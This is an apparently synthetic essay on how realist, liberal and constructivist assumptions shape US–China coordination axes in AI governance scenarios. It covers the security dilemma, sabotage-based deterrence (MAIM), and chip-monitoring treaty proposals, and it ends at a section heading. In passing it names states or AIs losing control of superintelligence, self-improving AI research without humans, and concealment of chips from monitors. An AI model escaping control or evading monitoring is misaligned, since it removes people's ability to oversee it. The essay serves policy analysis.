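# International relations theory assumptions in AI governance scenarios

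## Coordination axes and the theories of international relations

International relations theory is the branch of political science that tries to explain how states deal with one another, including why they go to war, when they cooperate, and whether they keep the agreements they sign. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies try to control artificial intelligence. Both subjects bear on scenarios, the written accounts of possible futures that researchers and officials use to prepare for advanced AI. These scenarios often include a coordination axis, a dimension that runs from less to more cooperation between states over AI. Scenario writers have to decide how bad or good relations between states could become at each end of the axis. That decision depends on their theoretical prior, the belief about how world politics works that they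 held before they started writing.

Most of these priors come from three schools of thought. Realists think rivalry is the normal condition of states. Liberal institutionalists think rules and monitoring can limit it, and constructivists think it depends on how states have come to see each other.

### How planners build a scenario set

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* defines a scenario as a consistent and plausible picture of a possible future that bears on a policy debate. Scenario writers describe what might happen and, unlike forecasters, don't have to predict what will. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, began using the term formally in the late 1950s, when they described states of the world in which to compare weapons and strategies. A scenario set is a group of alternative futures that authors publish together to cover a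 range of uncertainty.

The simplest common way to build scenarios is the two-by-two grid. Planners pick two uncertainties, draw each as a line between opposite outcomes, cross the lines, and write one future for each quadrant. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits the method to Pierre Wack, who worked at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, while Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, credit Ogilvy. Both say that Peter Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* spread the method and that it became the usual one. The grid is less simple than it looks, because planners of the same school interpret it in significantly different ways, as *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* found.

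The UK Government's *The Futures Toolkit* describes how to choose the axes. A group lists the forces driving change and places each on a chart of importance against certainty. The forces that are both important and uncertain become "critical uncertainties", and the group should have at least ten. For each one, participants describe two opposite extremes, which form the ends of an axis. They then sort the axes into two independent categories and choose one from each, so that the four resulting futures differ from one another. A British study of how society might change by 2050 used economic growth and technological progress as one axis, and social cohesion and trust in institutions as the other.

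Workshop participants choose the end points of each axis by judgement. A workshop sheet, the UK Government's *Scenarios*, allows 45 to 60 minutes for wording the outcomes and voting on the axes. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises planners to make the two extremes clear and specific. Its example for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". The example is clear, but it assumes that speed and fairness go together, so the axis has no place for a future in which AI spreads quickly and mostly among the rich.

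Adding more axes does not remove the difficulty. Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 variables, including race dynamics and international governance. The variables have 47 possible values in total, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. Kilian and colleagues reduced these to four by surveying experts and computing which combinations clustered together. Someone still had to list the possible values for international governance, and which combinations counted as plausible depended on the experts' own expectations.

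### One question on two axes

Suppose two teams ask how far the United States and China will coordinate over advanced AI. One team draws an axis from open conflict to managed rivalry, and the other draws one from managed rivalry to a binding treaty. Open conflict means sabotage, blockade or war over AI. In managed rivalry, both countries compete for the lead but keep a hotline and a few modest deals that either could leave. Under a binding treaty, both accept limits on what they build and let inspectors check.

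Each team now crosses its axis with fast or slow progress in AI and writes four futures. The two sets share only the two futures with managed rivalry, which is the best outcome on the conflict-to-rivalry axis and the worst on the rivalry-to-treaty axis. The choice of axis also affects which policies look worthwhile. Research into ways of verifying a treaty is useless in every future on the conflict-to-rivalry axis, and a plan to stop a crisis from turning into a war seems to have little purpose on the rivalry-to-treaty axis. The teams disagree about what is possible, which someone comparing the two documents might mistake for a disagreement about policy.

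The coordination axis could be lengthened to run from open conflict to binding treaty, but a two-by-two grid uses only the ends of each axis, so it would leave out managed rivalry, which falls in the middle. Using three positions on the axis would include managed rivalry but produce six futures instead of four. Scenario writers would still need some theory of how rivals behave to judge whether each position is plausible.

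### Realism

Realism is the family of theories in which anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them, makes states compete for power or security. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard statement of structural realism, begins with states that merely want to survive. Since no one will rescue them, they have to rely on "self-help".

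Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives competition from five assumptions:

- The system is anarchic.
- Every state has some capacity to attack.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- The most basic motive of states is survival.
- States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

The assumptions can lead to aggression in combination, though none implies it alone and the wish to survive is defensive. A state has reason to be afraid if it cannot read its neighbour's intentions, knows the neighbour is armed, and has no one to call for help. Its best protection is to be stronger than the neighbour, which reasons in the same way.

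Realists disagree about how much power is enough for a state. According to Karkour (2026) in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, Waltz thinks the system pushes states to preserve the existing balance of power, while Mearsheimer thinks great powers aim to become the only great power, or at least the only one in their region. On Waltz's view, a government might be content to match its rival's AI systems, while on Mearsheimer's it would want a decisive lead and would look for ways to use it.

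Realists see two obstacles to cooperation between states. One is concern about relative gains, or how much a state gains compared with its rival. If an agreement on AI were worth 10 to one country and 14 to the other, both would be better off signing, but the country with 10 might refuse because it would fall behind. The other obstacle is cheating. Mearsheimer stresses that cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because weapons can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheater to win outright. Any AI system that brought a sudden military advantage would pose the same danger. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton accordingly treats arms races and the balance of power as the natural starting points for a realist view of AI.

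Authors with realist priors therefore tend to remove the treaty end of the axis, though realism does not require this. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy worries about cheating, and he cites Cold War arms control agreements as an example. A realist can put a signed AI treaty at the far end of the axis, but would doubt that it would still constrain states after the balance of power behind it had shifted.

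AI may make even the permitted kind of deal, one that mirrors relative power, hard to reach. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, discusses a book by Ndzendze and Marwala that measures an "AI balance of power" from innovation scores, patents and technology exports. Arsenault objects that algorithms are largely invisible and that patents vary greatly in value. If Arsenault is right, two governments that wanted such a deal might not be able to agree on their relative power.

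### Liberal institutionalism

Liberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can sustain cooperation through rules, monitoring and repeated dealings. It is narrower than liberalism, which also makes claims about democracy and trade. Its central text is Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which examines whether economic cooperation could outlast the American dominance that had helped create it. Keohane accepts the realist premises that states are self-interested and that they exist in anarchy, with no government above them, but argues that these premises do not justify realists' pessimism about cooperation.

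Much of Keohane's argument depends on how he distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. Harmony exists when each state's policies, chosen without regard for others, happen to help the others anyway. Discord exists when governments see one another's policies as obstacles and either make no adjustment or try to and fail. Cooperation occurs when governments adjust conflicting policies so that they become compatible. It is therefore a reaction to conflict and is unnecessary without it. Keohane also argues that international regimes, the shared rules and expectations that govern an issue, are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive in conditions where they could not have been established.

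This theory gives a moderately hopeful picture of two rivals with a powerful new technology. Each wants the lead, but neither wants an accident that harms both or a war that nobody intended. The theory deals with such mixed interests, and according to it the main obstacle to cooperation is fear of cheating, which rules and monitoring can reduce. An author who accepts this view tends to remove the open-conflict end of the axis, or to treat it as a design failure that better institutions would have prevented. Keohane's remark about regimes also implies that timing matters, since rules that two governments set up early might last into a period when they could no longer negotiate them.

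Mearsheimer objects that liberal institutionalists built their theory for economic and environmental questions and have little to say where interests are fundamentally opposed. He cites Charles Lipson, himself a liberal institutionalist, who considered the prospects for cooperation distinctly poorer in security than in economics. The objection applies to AI because it is both a commercial product and a military asset. An author will find the treaty end of the axis reasonable if they treat AI as a trade issue but not if they treat it as a weapons issue, and this choice may go unnoticed.

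The definition also raises a problem for the axis itself, which usually treats conflict and cooperation as opposite ends. If Washington and Beijing each slowed their most dangerous AI work for purely domestic reasons, each would become safer as a result, even if they never communicated. Keohane would call this harmony, which has no obvious place on a line from conflict to cooperation.

### Constructivism

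According to constructivism, shared ideas, identities and norms shape what states want and whom they fear. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, disputes the realist inference from anarchy to self-help. Wendt argues that anarchy only permits war, by not preventing it, and does not determine who a state's enemies are. The United States viewed British missiles differently from Soviet ones for reasons unrelated to the hardware. Wendt also imagines two states that have never met. Each has a governing apparatus and wants to survive, but has no experience that would lead it to see the other as a threat. If they become hostile, it is because of how they have dealt with each other.

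On the constructivist view, what two rivals do with a powerful AI system depends on how each sees the other. The same American system might alarm Beijing and reassure London, even if neither could match it. Constructivist premises alone rule out neither end of the axis. Wendt accepts that states now live in a competitive world and disputes only the explanation. Still, constructivist authors tend not to treat open conflict as permanent, because the practices that created an enmity can in principle undo it. This does not mean that undoing it is easy. Wendt describes institutions, including hostile ones, as external facts that constrain people.

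Wendt also arranges security systems along a line that is itself a kind of coordination axis. In the competitive system, which matches the realist picture, each state counts the other's gain as its own loss. In the individualistic system, which matches the liberal institutionalist picture, states care about their own gains and are indifferent to each other's. In the cooperative system, states regard the security of each as the responsibility of all. Both example axes cover only part of this line. Even the rivalry-to-treaty axis can stop before the cooperative system, because states bound by a treaty with inspectors still do not trust each other.

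### Stated and silent assumptions

Readers can dispute an assumption that is stated in the text, such as "we assume that neither government will admit foreign inspectors to its data centres." An unstated assumption affects the scenarios in the same way, but its only trace is a coordination axis that stops at managed rivalry, and the author may not know it is there. Mearsheimer remarks in a footnote that policymakers seldom use theory self-consciously, though their views of institutions reflect an implicit preference for one theory over another.

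Goddard and Kertzer (2025), in *How to Put IR Theory Into Practice*, describe a NATO team's 1998 visit to Yale to explain the alliance's eastward expansion. The political scientist Bruce Russett asked whether expansion might threaten Russia and so impede democratic reform there, and one of the briefers answered that they had never thought of that. This single, secondhand anecdote shows that a group of professionals can miss a possibility that a rival theory would have ranked first, but it cannot show how common such gaps are.

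Business planners call this a "ghost scenario", which Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* as the future that an organization already takes for granted. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions that the managers agreed the business held, and wrote scenarios to challenge the most important ones. The two-by-two grid does not require planners to identify such assumptions, and Schultz, Crews and Lum report the complaint that it produces a "flatland" of futures in which current worldviews go largely unexamined.

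Stating a prior lets others check the reasoning, though it does not make the prior true. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers take what they can if the likely losses are acceptable. Because the premises of that theory are in print, Karkour can point out that it contradicts Mearsheimer's 2014 judgement that Russia had no aggressive aims beyond Crimea. Goddard and Kertzer also suggest saying in advance what would prove the view wrong. An author whose axis ends at managed rivalry could name an event that would lead them to extend it, such as both governments letting inspectors into their data centres.

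### Explaining and recommending

A theory may explain why rivals will race to build advanced AI, but the recommendation that one's own country should race does not follow from that explanation alone. Someone who expects a race might equally recommend hotlines or better protection against theft. The political scientist Paul Poast, whom Karkour quotes, separates realism as a way of analysing events from realism as a policy position, and argues that mistakes in the policy do not invalidate the analysis. Mearsheimer combines the two. He describes the theory as mainly descriptive but also prescriptive, since states ought to follow its logic if they want to survive.

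An author can treat the end point of a coordination axis either as a limit on what is possible or as a goal. Convergence Analysis notes that a variable that is fixed for one actor may be one that another can change. A realist tends to see the upper limit of coordination as fixed, while a liberal institutionalist tends to see it as something governments can raise. The UK Government's worksheet warns participants against giving attractive names to the scenarios they prefer, and the same preference can just as easily decide where they end an axis. Karkour warns more broadly that a theory can restrict the options so tightly that it rules out future political action and ends up justifying the status quo.

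Several kinds of evidence can help decide which priors to include in a set of AI scenarios. Theoretical arguments and formal models show what follows from given premises, while scenario texts and political speeches show which premises people use. Policy exercises and forecasting records come closer to testing these priors, although players in an exercise know that their choices will not cause a real war.

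## Must rival states fear each other's AI?

One reason to end a coordination axis at managed rivalry is the belief that two states that cannot trust each other must fear each other's AI, whatever their intentions. This belief rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He described groups living in anarchy, each gathering power in case the others attack. The others cannot be sure that this power is only for protection, so they gather more too, and everyone ends up better armed but no safer. As in Mearsheimer's later argument, no group has to be aggressive for this to start.

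In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the strength of the spiral varies greatly, depending partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. To judge which does, he suggested asking whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether a state that expects a war would do better to strike first or to wait. The spiral also depends on whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Fortifications cannot be used to invade, but a tank division can be used either to defend a border or to cross it. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

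| | Rivals cannot tell attack from defence | Rivals can tell attack from defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world: a state that arms for safety also threatens its neighbours | No dilemma, because peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay |
| **Defence has the advantage** | A mild dilemma: states misread each other, but each can afford to be safe | The safest world: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

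### Where AI fits

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its contributors disagree about which of these worlds AI would bring.

AI would create the most dangerous world if it let one state suddenly overwhelm another with systems that looked like ordinary commercial ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat this as a real possibility. They expect superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to speed up every kind of weapons research at once, which could make its sole owner impossible to challenge. The dilemma would be milder if nuclear weapons still protected the countries that own them, as the political scientist James Fearon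 argues they would. Even if China could not tell what an American data centre was for, it would not have to fear conquest.

If governments marked their military AI so that rivals could recognise it, each would get at least some warning that the other was arming, even if the technology still favoured the attacker. Some AI work already belongs in the safest world. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out that most measures for protecting AI infrastructure add little offensive power, and that getting better at tracing cyberattacks has no obvious drawback. Several writers would like to steer AI as a whole towards forms that favour defenders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think more research is needed to establish whether this is possible.

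AI is too general a technology to fit in one cell of the table. Rivals will probably struggle to tell its peaceful uses from its military ones, but it is still unclear whether it favours attack or defence. Jervis's two tests are hard to apply because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

Leaders may act on their beliefs about AI before anyone knows whether those beliefs are correct. In 1914, European governments expected attackers to win quickly. Trench warfare soon proved them wrong, but Jervis still treated that belief as a cause of the war. Mueller likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than its actual capabilities, and advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential.

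### The arms control dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspection would not easily remove the uncertainty. They compare technologies by how similar the civilian and military versions look and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely to check that a state is keeping an agreement. If the technology is deeply integrated, a close look exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because any inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat would reveal more than an honest state could accept.

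Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has a narrow niche, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visit a power plant learn little about the country's conventional forces. Ships and aircraft fall outside it because the military versions look different from the civilian ones. A large AI model has neither advantage. To find out what it was for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for its use, so Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

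AI also changes how easily people can recognise other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe examined the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years and found that the internal combustion engine made military equipment easier to distinguish from civilian equipment, while digital computing made it harder. They expect AI to make it harder too, because armies can quickly adapt civilian software and ships without crews no longer need the features that used to reveal their purpose.

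Governments can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to distinguish. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s military planners had put the missiles in hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. Anyone could then tell the two apart, although the planners had made the change for other reasons.

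Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI powers to create such differences on purpose. They doubt that one dominant state could impose the rules, since Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept building competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. A deal between two states would leave out other capable countries and the companies that do most of the development. They therefore propose a cartel, a small group of leading states and firms that would agree on standards and pressure everyone else to adopt them. Members might put verifiable marks in military AI, run it on separate hardware, and design it so auditors could trace its decisions. Outsiders would have to comply if they wanted military AI or security guarantees from members, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from buyers of civilian nuclear technology.

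Firms have joined schemes like this for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. The Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, gives firms customs checks and shared information across 86 countries, which they could not organise themselves.

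The cartel is vulnerable to deception. A government that hid military work inside a commercial model would leave out the mark that identifies military systems, and inspectors could catch it only with the intrusive access that put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe partly answer this by arguing that standards adopted early make later concealment harder. Iran, for example, found its nuclear work harder to hide because it had already accepted safeguards.

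They also admit that the cartel works only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage. The first state to reach AGI must not gain enough power to eliminate its rivals, states must not gain a large or lasting benefit from disguising weapons that are now easy to recognise, and the rules must not expose company secrets that matter to a member's security. If those conditions hold, the cartel belongs between managed rivalry and a binding treaty on the coordination axis, because its members accept audits but keep competing.

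### Speed and secrecy

A faster race might make rivals either more or less afraid. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply unsure of each other and faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI, provided governments could track one another's progress through signs such as test results and computing use. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate how sanctions or a blockade might escalate, and rivals with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

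Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sees speed as the danger because competitors cut corners. In 2023 companies sometimes held models back for months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage fears that similar pressure on armed forces could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene, or to an attack meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead. The superpowers had years to develop the doctrines and diplomatic habits that steadied the Cold War, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

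Kreps and Rendall and colleagues disagree mainly about secrecy. Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and fairly open, and Kreps concedes that a government that discloses its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, and if they are right, a faster race would also be less open. Even openness might not reassure states, because if AI favours the attacker, clear evidence that a rival is about to pull ahead is a reason for alarm.

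Brundage has the stronger evidence, because companies have already cut corners and no hostile governments have yet relied on a shared forecasting system. But that evidence comes from commercial competition, and Brundage accepts that bureaucracy and risk aversion may slow armed forces down. The dispute may also matter less than it did in 2025. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade, so the uncertain period could be short whatever governments do.

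Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races runs three risks: it may lose, it may provoke a war, and it or its rival may lose control of the AI. The third risk does not fit Herz's security dilemma, in which one state's protection is another's threat. If American researchers found a reliable way to keep AI under control, China would be safer for knowing it. For the same reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race.

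### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of a rival's AI need not lead to war, even on realist premises. Hendrycks and colleagues start from those premises and argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. States would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to produce such a system, and each government would hold back because it expected this. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

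Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at MAIM partly by rejecting both ends of the axis. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and they think states would break any treaty that lacked verification and the threat of force. They also think an open bid for monopoly would provoke an attack. That leaves a middle point where rivals distrust each other and may have signed nothing, yet each limits its most dangerous work. To steady the standoff, they propose two steps that would each move MAIM a little closer to a treaty. States would make clear in advance how they would respond to one another's projects, and they would allow inspections so that nobody mistakes a consumer service for a threat.

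Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised several objections in 2025, which Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates:

- The threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to act.
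- The threat might not deter, because a state that got to superintelligence before the attack came could then prevent it.
- Constant mutual scrutiny could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose a threshold, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack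 would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having rivals wreck it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still force a state determined to race to spend heavily on protection and reveal its intentions.

The reply's account of where the fear comes from is convincing, but its remedy is less so. Governments may misjudge a rival's progress under any policy, but they are more likely to act on the mistake if they always stand ready to sabotage. A threat that only slows a state determined to race also falls short of the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues first described.

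Leaders may also be unwilling to strike at all. Rendall and colleagues think that many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over work that looked harmless. They do not rule out an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and then copy them. Sabotage would then destroy the research Beijing hoped to use.

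### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr has since proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. It assumes that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and above all make its society and infrastructure harder to disrupt. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack rather than on a constant threat to strike early.

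Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience first. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Another RAND paper finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition that follows.

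These strategies and MAIM take opposite approaches to protecting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify them, because a state that made its project safe from sabotage would seem to be preparing to dominate. Mazarr wants to harden and disperse them, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. This is again Jervis's problem of telling attack from defence, since a fortified data centre is defensive if it houses a commercial product but part of an attack if it houses a weapon.

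Mazarr's plan could itself start the spiral, because if each country has to keep investing to avoid falling behind, each will see the other's investment as a reason to invest more. Mazarr also accepts that a single sharp threshold in AI progress could undermine his whole argument. Rendall and colleagues think such a jump is possible, and suggest that AI's growing role in writing AI software may be an early stage of it.

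### What makes fear unavoidable

Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation unavoidable on two conditions, that states are rational and that they take no cooperative measures. A scenario author who wants fear to be unavoidable without the second condition has to assume a good deal more:

- **A lead in AI is decisive and lasting.** An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes this view to its limit, with a nearly infinite advantage for the winner and governments that rush out unsafe systems to avoid losing.
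- **Leaders believe this in time to act on it.** A decisive advantage that they dismiss as science fiction will not frighten them.
- **Nobody can separate military AI from civilian AI at an acceptable price.** The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would have to fail, and so would less intrusive kinds of inspection.
- **States cannot protect themselves without seeming to prepare an attack.** Otherwise they could invest in resilience and alarm nobody.
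- **Each government sees the other as a likely enemy.** Wendt denies that this follows from anarchy alone.
- **Neither government fears a shared accident more than it fears its rival.** If both did, they would have a reason to help each other with safety.

The argument that rival states must fear each other's AI depends most on the assumption that a lead would be decisive. If a state can recover from second place, it has time to inspect, negotiate or catch up. An author who allows for that possibility cannot use the security dilemma to justify ending the axis at managed rivalry.

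## Can treaties and agencies bind great powers?

A government that has time to negotiate over AI still needs a reason to expect its rival to keep the agreement. No court or police force can make a great power obey a treaty, so the reason has to be what each state gains by complying. Liberal institutionalists think a well-designed agreement can make compliance worthwhile, even for rivals. Two recent proposals apply this idea to superintelligence: a scenario in which the United States and China delay it until 2040, and a draft treaty that would halt work towards it for decades if necessary.

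### Cooperation without an enforcer

Keohane's *After Hegemony* uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain cooperation. In this game, two players do well if both hold back, but each does even better by cheating while the other holds back. Players who meet only once will both cheat, but those who expect to meet many times may hold back, because cheating now can lose them the other's cooperation later. For this to work, each has to notice when the other cheats, be able to respond, and care enough about the future.

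International regimes help to create these conditions, first through monitoring. Agreed rules define what counts as cheating, and reports or inspections show whether anyone has cheated, which also lets an honest state prove that it has complied. A government caught breaking one promise damages its reputation and will struggle to find partners for the next agreement, so it can lose more from a breach than the agreement was worth. Regimes also link issues, so a government can concede something on AI in return for something on trade. Finally, they make bargaining easier, because the parties already have a forum, staff and procedures when a new problem comes up.

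One of Keohane's test cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. It failed to stop its members from bidding against one another for scarce oil in 1979. It did better in 1980, when its officials encouraged governments and companies to use their stocks, although stocks were unusually high that year. This is modest evidence that a deal between Washington and Beijing would work, since the agency's members were mostly allies who all wanted cheap oil.

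Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal extended the theory in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They argue that states shape an agreement to fit the problem it has to solve. Three of their conjectures concern problems that a treaty on superintelligence would face at the same time. If states are strongly tempted to cheat, they should restrict membership and give more work to a central body. If they quarrel over who gains most, they should bring in more issues so that everyone has something to trade. If they cannot foresee how things will develop, they should make the agreement flexible.

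### A deal to delay superintelligence

In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, by ten years. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading the change over about a decade instead of a single year.

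Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, reduced the deal to four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. Both countries forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly. Companies publish how they train their models. Companies in other countries are free to catch up. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have added since it began.

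The deal includes the last principle because a decade of chip production would make any new race much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Each country therefore gives the other an off switch for its new data centres, or builds them in a third country where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Both governments accept this threat in advance, whereas the deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends on sabotage that no one has agreed to.

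The monitoring concentrates on chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that only a few companies can design or make AI chips. Both governments would put auditors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would help locate most of the rest, so the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

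Some cheating would still succeed. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started hiding chips a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence (quoted in a reader's comment under the group's follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*). The group calculates that a secret project of about this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the deal has a deadline.

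The group thinks the deal is unlikely. Friedman's critical 2026 essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply a chance of about 2% to 8% that the two countries sign the deal and it is still in good order a decade later. 80,000 Hours gives higher odds, 5% to 20%, but for "Plan A (or something like it)". Kokotajlo had changed his estimate by early August, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

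### A treaty to halt it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a stricter proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop general AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. They want every country to join because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

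The limits depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. No one could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

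At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

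Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues point out that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² within five years, which is below the threshold for monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to check on through interviews and intelligence work.

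The features that Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal identified show how far the two designs differ.

| Feature | *AI 2040* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The United States and China first, then all countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain | A coalition led by the United States and China that seeks global participation |
| Scope | Limits on AI progress, with research made public | Limits on training, with dangerous research banned |
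| Central bodies | No global regulator; countries regulate their own companies and verify one another's | A technical body that coordinates limits and verification |
| Control | Case-by-case bargaining, in which stronger countries count for more | An Executive Council of the United States and China that can add members |
| Flexibility | A ceiling on AI ability that both countries raise together | Thresholds that members can change, until AI is safe to develop |

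### Who gains more

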